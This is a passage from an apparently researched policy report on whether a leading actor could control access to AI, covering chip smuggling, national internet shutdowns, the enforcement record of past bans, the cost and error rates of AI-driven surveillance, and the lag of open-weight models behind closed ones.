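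A million new H100-equivalents a year would still improve the outsiders' position. If they started with 2 million and the leader's 18 million grew 2.5-fold a year, they would hold about 1.7% of the combined total after three years instead of 0.7%. They could also replace chips that failed, so wear would no longer shrink their supply. But most of the new chips would go to Chinese companies, and other countries would get them only if Beijing allowed it.

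Huawei's chips are also harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. China is nonetheless moving its companies towards domestic suppliers before it is forced to. Tom's Hardware reports that Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, and cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

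US chip exports could increase China's computing power faster than Huawei's production could. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

### Smuggling

Smuggled chips are the other source of new supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling grew from about 160,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

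Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It added up chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. It also estimated sales by dealers inside China, where reselling the chips is legal, which gave a median of 700,000. The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected, and Epoch assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of it.

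Two cases account for most of the known chips. US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company, although the indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million worth reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. It is still unclear where the other 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China.

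Customs records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Restricted buyers can also order chips from the manufacturer through front companies. Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips this way after TSMC had stopped supplying it openly, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an article from the US think tank CSIS.

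Smuggling could help outsiders more than a small domestic chip industry would, because it can grow with the leader's production. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about 3% of the world's AI computing power. If outsiders started with 10% of the total and kept receiving 3% of the leader's new chips, they would hold about 3.5% after three years in which the total grew 2.5-fold each year. That is about five times the share they would hold without smuggling.

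That leak depends on legal sales to many buyers in many countries. A consolidator that sent new chips only to a few dozen sites it guarded itself would leave smugglers much less to divert. It would also lose foreign customers, including government-backed AI projects, but a government that valued control more than sales could probably afford the loss.

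## Can internet shutdowns and firewalls cut people off from AI?

People who have a saved model and the chips to run it can use it without a network. Everyone else reaches AI through cables and radio links, which a government can shut off within its borders whether or not the model's provider agrees.

### How a state closes a network

A government can order telecoms companies to stop service in one district or everywhere. Russian law requires them to do so whenever the Federal Security Service asks, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Moscow residents turn to pagers, printed maps as Russia enforces internet 'whitelist'* (2026).

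A government can also cut its country off from the rest of the internet while leaving the domestic network running. Networks find one another by announcing routes, which are lists of the addresses each can deliver to. If a country's gateway company withdraws its announcements, networks abroad have no route for sending traffic to it. Iran did this in part during protests in November 2019. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that the share of Iranian address blocks with an announced route fell from 85.1% to 54.7%. In 2026 the state gateway company left most routes in place and discarded the traffic that arrived, so Iran would have looked connected to anyone monitoring only the routes.

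A less drastic method is to filter out certain sites or kinds of traffic. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) describes how Iran does this. When a device looks up the address of a banned site, the filter returns a false address that leads to a block page. On encrypted connections, the device usually sends the site's name before encryption starts, so the filter can read the name and break the connection. The filter can also block whole kinds of traffic, including that of virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted links to computers elsewhere that fetch blocked sites for the user.

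An approved list reverses the rule and blocks everything the government has not specifically allowed.

| Method | AI uses it breaks | AI uses that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Operators stop all service | Every hosted model, all downloads, computing shared between homes | Models already on a local machine |
| Gateway withdraws routes or discards foreign traffic | Models hosted abroad, foreign download sites | Local models, and models hosted inside the country |
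| Filtering by name or type | Services on the blocked list | Unlisted services, domestic services, local models |
| Approved list | Every service the state has not approved | Approved hosted models, local models |

A government using the last three methods can leave people with a hosted model that it supervises. A company with enough chips inside Iran could have served an open-weight model over the domestic network while the gateway was closed.

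### Afghanistan, Iran and Russia

*KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* (2026), by the digital rights group Access Now, counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The Wire's *India, Asia Pacific and the surge of internet shutdowns in 2025* (2026) reports that 75 of the 2025 shutdowns continued into 2026.

The total is a poor measure of how many people lost access because counting methods differ widely. Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) counts 29 shutdowns in Eastern Europe and Central Asia in 2025, including those in Russia. A Russian monitoring project cited by the Kyiv Independent recorded more than 11,900 outages in Russia alone over seven months.

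Afghanistan had one of the most complete national shutdowns. Cloudflare's *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions* (2025) reports that the Taliban began closing fibre-optic connections in mid-September 2025 to "prevent immorality", eventually in as many as 15 provinces. The whole country went offline at about 5 p.m. local time on 29 September. According to Cloudflare, service returned at about 4:15 p.m. on 1 October, some 47 hours later. *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025), by IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, reports that measured connectivity fell below 5%.

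The Afghan shutdown also cut off mobile calls and text messages, according to the UN's *Out of reach* (2025). AFP's *Error 404* (2025) reports that banks stopped working, airlines grounded planes, and some residents of Herat and Kandahar travelled to border towns to pick up a signal from Iran or Pakistan.

Iran's shutdowns have become longer and more selective. In June 2025, during its war with Israel, the government cut international traffic by about 90%, although millions of people kept partial access. During mass protests on 8 January 2026, traffic fell almost to zero in a little over two hours. Even the domestic network went down at first, cutting access to banking and government services, according to *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) by Filterwatch, an Iranian digital rights project.

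The government began restoring access later in January, but only to approved services, and traffic remained at about a quarter of its earlier level. Aceto and colleagues name ChatGPT, Google, Gmail and GitHub among the approved services, but not Hugging Face. OpenAI has long left Iran off its list of supported countries, so Iranians might still have had to hide their location from the company to use ChatGPT.

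The second shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted about 87 days, until 26 May. Web traffic fell by 98% on the first morning, according to *Iran's internet blackout passes 1,000 hours as connectivity drops to near zero* (Jacobs, 2026). Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that the number of Iranian computers visible from abroad fell to about 1% of normal. When access returned, that number appeared to rise to 3.6 times normal, mostly because equipment at the gateway was sending false replies. Traffic is a better measure, and it was only about 40% of its earlier level the day after the shutdown ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026).

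Russia mostly cuts mobile internet, one region at a time, and blames Ukrainian attacks. The cuts began in May 2025 and totalled 37,166 hours by the end of the year. May to December has fewer than 6,000 hours, so the total must include overlapping outages, on average about six at once. LB.ua's *ЦПД: росіянам і далі вимикатимуть мобільний інтернет* (2026) reports a Ukrainian government centre's claim that Moscow went 19 days without mobile internet in early 2026. The centre may be biased because Ukraine is at war with Russia, but the Kyiv Independent also describes at least a week of widespread disruption in Moscow.

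During these outages, Russian phones can reach only sites on an approved list. Lifehacker's *Какие сайты входят в белый список в России* (2026) names state services, banks, supermarkets, taxis, and services from the technology companies Yandex and VK. Yandex has an AI assistant, Alice, so Russians may still be able to use a domestic chatbot on their phones when foreign ones stop working. The outages generally leave home broadband on, so people can still use other hosted models at home.

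### How China and Italy acted against AI services

China's Great Firewall, a permanent filter that blocks foreign websites, keeps ordinary users from reaching foreign AI services such as ChatGPT. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, public AI services must follow the state's content requirements, and those that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. Article 20 of the rules lets the internet regulator arrange technical measures against foreign services that break them. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store the month the rules took effect.

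OpenAI also refuses users in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API requests from there. Even if Beijing opened the firewall, people in China would still need OpenAI's permission to use its models.

China has also blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but this has done much less to keep people from open models. Users can download many of the same files from ModelScope or from sites that copy Hugging Face's collection. The government tolerates these sources, and China has a strong domestic industry that depends on open models, so we cannot judge from this case how well a determined effort to block downloads would work.

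Italy used privacy law against DeepSeek, a Chinese company. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but removing an app from a store doesn't delete it from phones or close the company's website.

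The authority had more success with ChatGPT in 2023, because OpenAI responded to its order by blocking Italian users itself. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after making changes. Neither order stopped anyone from running an open model. An Italian company could run DeepSeek's published weights on its own servers without sending any data to China.

### Getting around a shutdown

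VPNs work best against filters that block particular sites. Before 2026, millions of Iranians routinely used them, according to Mint's *The longest internet blackout in history Is crippling Iran’s economy* (2026). A filter that allows only approved sites blocks almost all VPNs, because their servers are not on the approved list. Aceto and colleagues conclude that nothing relying on ordinary connections worked during the January shutdown.

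Approved lists still leave some gaps. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Russian government began acting against banned sites that hid behind approved ones. In Iran, sellers offered scarce connections, but *The price of access*, an analysis of the country's wartime internet, reports that the price of a gigabyte rose from about 100,000 rials to between 4 million and 7 million, at least 40 times as much.

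The Los Angeles Times reports that Tehran residents at times paid about $7.50 per gigabyte, compared with $2.25 for 30 gigabytes in normal times. These prices affect some uses of AI much more than others. The table shows what some common uses would cost at each price.

| Use | Data needed | Normal price | Shutdown price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 typed questions with one-page answers | about 0.01 GB | under 1 cent | 8 cents |
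| Downloading an eight-billion-weight model | 4 GB | $0.30 | $30 |
| Downloading a 30-billion-weight model | 15 GB | $1.13 | $113 |
| Downloading Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | $117 | $11,700 |

Someone with even a slow, expensive connection could keep using a hosted model if the provider accepted them, but most households could not download a large model over such a connection.

Satellite links bypass the national gateway. Civil rights groups have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, into Iran since 2022. That is one for every 1,800 people, but several people can share a terminal. From 11 January 2026 the government jammed the signals, and in some places up to 80% of the data was lost. Jacobs cites a report that owning a terminal can now be punished by death.

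Starlink also depends on one company. SpaceX gave Iranians free access in January, but Musk had earlier ordered the service shut down over parts of Ukraine, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Aceto and colleagues. SpaceX now also owns an AI developer and Cursor. Satellites would offer little protection against a consolidator that controlled SpaceX or could give it orders.

Some Iranians used apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and downloaded one of them, Noghteha, more than 72,000 times between 8 and 10 January. Such apps could carry a typed question to a neighbour running an AI model, but they can't replace a connection to a data centre. Aceto and colleagues warn that nobody has independently checked Noghteha's security.

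### What still works on a local machine

A shutdown immediately cuts off access to hosted models, but it doesn't affect a model that is already on someone's computer. An Iranian with a 30-billion-weight model on a gaming computer could have used it throughout the 87 days to translate, write, program or get medical information, as long as they had electricity. To stop this, the government would have had to find the computer.

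During the shutdown, people who had not already saved a model could only get one from someone nearby or over the domestic network, if anyone there was sharing one. Iran's first local disruptions came on 29 December, ten days before the national shutdown. That was enough time to download a small model at normal speeds, but few people would have known that they needed to. During a month of partial service in February, they could download one if they could reach a site that had the files.

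A saved model also has no information about events after its training. During the bombing, Iranians most needed to know where the attacks were and whether their relatives were safe. They could use a saved model to learn how to treat a burn, but not to find out which hospital was open.

A shutdown also stops people from downloading new versions and security fixes or pooling computers in different places, and it prevents most work by AI agents. An agent that books travel, searches for suppliers or answers email has to connect to the companies involved. A coding agent can edit files on its owner's computer, but it often needs to download other people's software. Iran's domestic network might have let agents use local banks and shops, while a complete cut-off like Afghanistan's would leave them only the files already on the machine.

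In an internet shutdown, a translator with an AI model saved on their computer might lose little, while a company that uses AI agents for its purchasing would have to go back to ordering by phone, if the phones still worked.

### What a shutdown costs the state

Businesses lose much more than access to AI when the internet is shut down. Afshin Kolahi, a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, estimated the direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day, according to AP's *Iran’s monthslong internet shutdown is crushing businesses in an already battered economy* (2026). Over 87 days, that comes to between $2.6 billion and $3.5 billion. Kolahi put the indirect losses at about twice the direct ones.

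The business lobby has a reason to exaggerate the losses, but the government's own communications minister gave a similar figure of about $35 million a day, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Obustava interneta dodatno otežava život Irancima usred rata* (2026). The minister also said that about 10 million people had jobs that depended on connectivity. The number of jobs the shutdown destroyed is less clear. Officials put total job losses at one million, according to Gulf News' *Digital bomb* (2026), but air strikes and a US blockade were also damaging the economy.

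Iran's rulers, facing a war and recent mass protests, kept the network closed for almost three months despite the losses. The Taliban reconnected Afghanistan after two days. Afghanistan had no domestic substitute like Iran's to keep its banks working, which probably made the losses harder to bear.

Iran built its domestic network partly to make long shutdowns affordable. Filterwatch (2026) reports that a government document approved in February 2026 requires the country to be able to disconnect that network from the global internet in a crisis. The authorities also gave some people an open connection while everyone else remained cut off. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) describes "white SIMs", SIM cards that let loyalists and other approved users go online. Combs's *Iranian authorities announce 'Internet Pro scheme'* (2026) reports that in April the Supreme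 National Security Council approved a paid scheme called Internet Pro to keep businesses going.

Selective access recovers only part of the loss, because a business also needs its customers to be online. AP interviewed a fashion designer in Tehran who sold through an Instagram page with more than 30,000 followers. An open connection would have let the designer post again, but most followers could not have seen the posts. A company selling an AI service to the public would have the same problem.

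Russia's approved list shows how much a government has to let through. It includes apps that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the list had more than 900 services by November 2026, and that the digital development minister, Maksut Shadaev, said it was close to the technical limit for telecoms operators. Any service left off the list stops working, including AI tools that factories and hospitals may have come to rely on.

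Blocking only AI services would cost much less than shutting down the network. A government could add a few dozen providers and download sites to a filter without disrupting payments or telephones. But companies increasingly build AI into search engines, office software and cloud services. Encryption prevents the filter from detecting whether a customer of Amazon's cloud is storing photographs or using a model, so a government might have to block the whole service or persuade Amazon to separate the two.

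How much a country still loses by blocking foreign AI depends on what it can use instead. China can keep ChatGPT out for years because Chinese companies offer capable models to a very large home market. Iran can't easily copy this. Its deputy communications minister, Ehsan Chitsaz, said in May that a fully domestic internet like China's was "in no way feasible" for a country without such a market, according to *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access*. A consolidator with its own leading models and data centres would be in an even stronger position than China. It could block foreign AI and still supply its army, its industry and the users it approved over the same network.

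## Would AI surveillance make a ban enforceable?

To take away the models saved on home computers, a government would first have to find out who has them. Governments and companies have tried to stop people from making, keeping or sharing other things that are easy to hide. Some of those bans failed and others have largely held, and the reasons help show what AI surveillance could change.

### Alcohol, music, bitcoin and uranium

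From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcohol. The ban destroyed the legal industry. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, a reprint of a 2006 article by the historian Jack Blocker, counts 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none a decade later. Small producers took their place. Grape growers, for example, could still sell concentrate that people turned into wine, and the law let people keep alcohol at home for themselves, their families and their guests.

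During Prohibition, drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level, then rose to 60–70% over several years, according to estimates in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991). The estimates are based on deaths, mental illness and crime, because illegal sellers publish no sales figures. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease, by only 10–20%. Blocker sees a larger effect, because Americans drank less than half as much just after repeal as they had before the ban, but by then the Great Depression had also left them with less money.

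The government never had many people to enforce Prohibition. The Wickersham Commission, which President Hoover appointed to study law enforcement, found that the Prohibition service had between 1,372 and 2,836 enforcement staff a year, in a country of more than 100 million people. On average, about 40% of them had to be replaced each year. By mid-1930 the service had dismissed 1,604 people for offences that included bribery, extortion and theft, and the commission warned that many more cases had probably gone undiscovered.

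American record companies faced a similar shortage of manpower in 2003, when they began suing people who shared music online. Their investigators used ordinary file-sharing software, recorded the network addresses of people offering songs, and made internet providers reveal the names behind them. A survey in Pew Charitable Trusts' *The Impact of Recording Industry Suits Against Music File Swappers* (2004) found that the share of online Americans who said they downloaded music halved within months, although some may have kept downloading without admitting it.

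The effect didn't last. By 2008 the record companies had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to the digital rights group EFF (2008), which opposed the campaign. Tens of millions of Americans were still sharing music. If 20 million people were sharing it, about one in 670 had faced legal action in five years. The companies also accused a woman who had died months earlier, and a grandmother whose Apple computer couldn't run the software she had supposedly used.

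Music piracy later declined because people had a better legal choice. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that visits to music piracy sites fell by 40.3% in 2025 and attributes the drop to licensed streaming. MUSO sells anti-piracy services, so it has no obvious reason to play down enforcement. A consolidator could use the same approach with AI, since people who have an approved assistant that does most of what they want have less reason to risk keeping a banned model.

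China's 2021 ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for a ban on private computing. Miners run specialised computers that compete to add transactions to bitcoin's records and earn new coins. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) estimated miners' locations from data supplied by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. China's reported share of the world total fell from nearly half in the spring of 2021 to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22.29% in September. Many miners had probably kept working and used VPNs to appear to be abroad, because nobody could have rebuilt so much capacity in a month. They spread their machines over small sites and used off-grid electricity.

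China's reported Bitcoin mining capacity in September was 30.47 quintillion calculations a second. Even if every miner had used the most efficient machines of the time, which needed about 30 joules per trillion calculations, they would have drawn about 900 megawatts. That is close to Epoch AI's early-November 2026 estimate for the Colossus 2 data centre, and at CoreWeave's ratio of power to chips it would run about 600,000 H100s. Four years later, China was still the third-largest mining country, with about 14% of the total, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025).

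Controls on nuclear material have worked much better against smugglers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recorded 4,626 incidents between 1993 and 2025 in which radioactive material was outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 were likely connected to trafficking or malicious use. Most seizures of material that could be used in a weapon involved grams, and the last one involving kilograms was in 1994. A simple uranium bomb takes tens of kilograms. The number of successful sales is unknown, but no group outside a government is known to have built a nuclear weapon.

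Governments are harder to control than smugglers. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 inspections and other checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024, but it depends on countries to let its staff in. In June 2026 the IAEA (2026) said that it no longer knew what had happened to the nuclear material at the Iranian sites attacked a year earlier. The EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, estimates that Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, close to weapons grade, in June 2025.

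### Why the nuclear controls held

Uranium is easier to control than alcohol or music because few plants can enrich it, nobody can copy it, and few people want it. Inspectors therefore have few places to watch. Alcohol and music had many suppliers and millions of willing customers, so shutting down one supplier mostly sent people to another.

| What the ban covers | Who can supply it | Can users make more? | What gives it away | Demand |
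|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-usable uranium | A few large plants | No | Large buildings, special equipment, radiation | Very low |
| Alcohol | Anyone with sugar and yeast | Yes, in days | Smell, deliveries, drunkenness | Very high |
| Shared music | Anyone with a copy | Yes, in minutes | Network address of the person sharing | Very high |
| Bitcoin mining | Owners of special machines | No, they must buy machines | Electricity, heat, network traffic | High while it pays |
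| Small open models | Anyone with a copy | Yes, in minutes | Little, if the owner stays offline | Probably high |
| Largest open models | Anyone with a copy, but few can run them | The file, but not the chips | Electricity, heat, chip purchases | High among companies |

Small models have most of the features that made music hard to control. Record companies caught people when they offered songs to others, but someone can use a saved model for years without sharing it, so small models are even harder to detect in that respect. The largest models are more like bitcoin mining. They need expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, and a government can look for both without reading anyone's messages. AI surveillance would therefore make the most difference to a ban on small models, which older methods are least able to detect.

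### Watching everyone at once

Close surveillance of a population used to take a very large staff. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for about 16 million people, plus a larger number of informers. At the same ratio, a country of 250 million would need about 1.4 million full-time staff.

Language models can do much of the reading that surveillance requires. If 100 million households each sent 200 messages a day, averaging 20 words, the government would have 400 billion words to read daily. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000, so the work would take about 3.3 million people. For a model, the same messages would be roughly 530 billion tokens. At 10 cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small model, processing them would cost about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. Longer instructions and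 second checks might multiply that several times, but it would still be a small part of a national budget.

Video costs more. If a model uses 250 tokens per image, analysing one image per second from a camera would cost about $790 a year at the same price per token. Analysing one image every ten seconds would cost about $79. Software built only to recognise faces or number plates is much cheaper.

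The government also has to get the data. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and receiver's devices can read a message. To read those messages, a government would have to ban such apps, break into the phones, or make manufacturers install software that checks messages before the phone encrypts them.

Some governments have started to use AI in this way. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use it to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for signs of support for Hamas. In April, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help choose whom to deport and track who leaves the country. At that price, linking official records seems affordable, but the purchase is poor evidence that the system picks the right people.

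Broad access to AI includes access for police forces that want to use it against the public, and closing their accounts with an AI provider would not necessarily stop the surveillance. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with a tool for monitoring protests on social media. The tool itself appeared to run on a version of Meta's open-weight Llama.

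The best evidence on whether AI surveillance works comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues compared local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems with records of unrest. Officials bought more after protests, and there was less unrest afterward in places that had bought more. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2021) found that digital surveillance led local governments to make more targeted arrests of activists and to spend less on public services.

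Both studies concern people who act in public or organise with others. A camera in a square can identify protesters but can't detect someone translating a document at home. The bitcoin miners are better evidence on private computing. Many of them escaped one of the world's most extensive surveillance systems, even though their machines ran day and night, which made them easier to find than most AI users. But China may not have tried very hard to find them, and a consolidator that saw private AI as a threat to its rule would probably try hard to find its users.

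### Enforcers who can't be bribed

AI could also reduce a government's dependence on people who might refuse to help. A Prohibition agent could take money to ignore a warehouse, and a clerk who recognised a neighbour's name could discard the file. Software that sorts the records gives such people fewer chances to interfere. It could also monitor officers, for example by flagging one whose raids never find anything.

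With AI surveillance, fewer people would be worth bribing, but each would be worth much more to bribe. An administrator who could edit the list of suspects, or a hacker, could remove thousands of names at once. Suspects might also learn which words or habits the software ignores.

A government that rents its AI also depends on the company that supplies it, as the Pentagon found when Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance. An actor determined to control AI would be safer holding the weights of its own model, which it could train to follow orders that a person or a supplier's model would refuse.

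Someone still has to enter the house and take the computer. Until robots can do that reliably, a government needs police officers who are willing to raid homes over a file on a disk. They may be less willing if the public thinks the law is absurd, or if raids keep finding nothing.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose that 10,000 of a country's 100 million households secretly run a banned model. The government has a test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The test would flag 9,900 households that run the model and about 100,000 that don't, so only about 9% of the flagged households would be running it.

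If a second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first test's, applying it to only the flagged households would leave about 9,800 guilty households and 100 innocent ones. About 99% of the households still flagged would then be guilty.

| | Guilty households flagged | Innocent households flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 9,900 | about 100,000 | 9% |
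| Second test, independent errors | about 9,800 | about 100 | 99% |
| Second test, which repeats 20% of the false alarms | about 9,800 | about 20,000 | 33% |

The last row is more realistic, because two tests often make the same mistake for the same reason. A family with a powerful gaming computer may use a lot of electricity, buy expensive graphics cards and download very large files. Tests based on electricity use and purchases may both flag that family, and a third test based on downloads would do little to clear it.

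Different tests can also miss the same users. Suppose that half of the 10,000 households run small models on offline laptops that none of the tests can detect, while the tests work as described on the other half. Two tests would find about 4,900 households and miss 5,100. Repeating the tests every month would find few of the rest, because the tests still couldn't detect the offline laptops.

False alarms protect people only if the government cares about avoiding them. Teams of four officers searching two homes a day could visit all 110,000 flagged households in a year with about 1,000 officers, fewer than the Prohibition service had in any year. A US judge would be unlikely to approve a search with a 9% chance of finding something, but a consolidator that controlled the courts could accept 100,000 raids that found nothing. The raids might even help it by frightening people who had a model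 into deleting it.

With more users, a larger share of the flags would be correct, but there would be more homes to search. If a million households had a banned model, 91% of the households flagged by the first test would have one, but searching all those flagged in a year would take almost 10,000 officers.

### What a household gives away

No existing test for private AI use is known to come close to those error rates. A real test would have to combine several weak signs, which depend heavily on the hardware.

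| Equipment | Power while working | Other traces | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with a very small model | A few watts | One small download | Almost every household has a phone |
| Laptop with an eight-billion-weight model | Roughly 50 to 100 watts | A 4 GB download | Office work, films, games |
| Gaming computer with a 30-billion-weight model | Up to about 600 watts for the graphics card | Purchase of the card, a 15 GB download | Games, video editing |
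| 44 gaming cards with Kimi K3 | Up to about 25 kilowatts | Bulk purchase, extra wiring, heat, noise | A small business, cryptocurrency mining |

Monitoring electricity use would help detect the last set-up but would be almost useless against the first two. An average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day. Running a large gaming card at full power for an hour adds 0.6 kilowatt-hours, or 2%, and playing a game would add the same amount. An hour on a laptop would add about 0.2%.

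Police have used electricity records and heat to find indoor cannabis growers, whose lamps run for many hours a day. In the early 1990s federal agents in Oregon examined Danny Kyllo's electricity bills, then used a thermal camera to find unusual heat coming from his home. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that using the camera from the street was a search, which normally requires a warrant. Asking a model a few questions each evening produces far less heat than growing cannabis under lamps, so the camera would be unlikely to help even if the law allowed it.

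Purchase records would identify too many people, because most owners of graphics cards that can run a model probably bought them to play games. Chip tracking wouldn't narrow the list much, since the mechanisms under discussion mainly cover data-centre chips.

Download records are more revealing, particularly old ones. Internet providers can see that a customer connected to Hugging Face and received 15 gigabytes, even if encryption hides the name of the file. A government that had such records from before a ban would have a list of people to question, although many would have deleted their models. Someone who copied the file from a friend's memory stick would not be on the list.

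Output is weak evidence that someone has used a banned model. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its own detector of AI-written text because of its low accuracy. It had caught 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. Applied to the 100 million households, those rates would produce 2,600 correct flags and 9 million false ones. Newer detectors do better, but even a perfect one couldn't distinguish a letter written by a banned model from one written by an approved assistant, so it would work only if the consolidator had banned all AI.

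A government would probably learn more by searching the computers themselves. Microsoft, Apple and Google supply the operating systems on most personal devices, so a government could order these three companies to make the devices search for known model files and report them. In 2021 Apple announced a more limited system that would check photos for images of child abuse, but dropped it after privacy experts objected. Users could avoid such a search by installing a free operating system such as Linux or by keeping one computer permanently offline, though few people would know how or take the trouble.

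The users most likely to escape detection are therefore those who run a small model on an ordinary offline machine and tell nobody. A newspaper or factory would find a model much harder to hide, because its staff would know about it and one of them might report it.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that a society might need this degree of surveillance. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A "black ball" would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, and ordinary policing would not stop all of them in time.

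Besides trying to prevent such a discovery or to change what people want, Bostrom considers two main ways to survive it: policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, and global government strong enough to stop states. In his example of such policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. If this cost about $140 a year per person, he calculates, the whole world could be monitored for less than 1% of its output. At the prices assumed earlier, that budget would cover having a model examine one image per person every ten seconds, before counting the tags and the officers.

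Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should build this system now, and he acknowledges that it could support a permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that better surveillance could remove the weaknesses that brought down earlier totalitarian states, and that a world government would have no free neighbours to make its subjects doubt it. On that view, the surveillance system might be as bad as many of the disasters it is meant to prevent.

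Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object on different grounds in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that keeping AI in a few hands concentrates power and makes society more fragile, because everyone then depends on a few controllers who may fail. They would rather strengthen defences against attacks, for example by fixing software flaws and preparing for epidemics. Their argument is persuasive for dangers that leave time to respond, but much less so for Bostrom's example, since no city can prepare for a bomb that any resident could build.

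The enforcer's goal matters more for enforcement than whether AI is a black ball. If one person with a banned model could start a deadly epidemic, even the table's best case, which leaves about 200 users undetected, might be unacceptable. A consolidator that only wants to stay ahead has a much easier job. It could miss all 5,000 people with offline laptops, as long as it found the companies, laboratories and armed groups that could use AI on a larger scale.

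## Are ageing open models still a counterweight to a leader?

People who evade a ban would still have the models they had already saved. Whether they could use those models to restrain a consolidator depends on how far the models trail the consolidator's own and how quickly that gap widens once nobody publishes new open models.

### How far open models trail now

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months. The gap averaged 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. That is about the difference between GPT-5, which scores 150, and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had put the gap at three months and 7 points.

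The lag changes with each release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used another index to find when a publicly available closed model had first matched each open one. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December.

These scores probably overstate how useful open models are. Developers can train a model on exercises that closely resemble a published test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Claude Fable 5, but SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their daily work.

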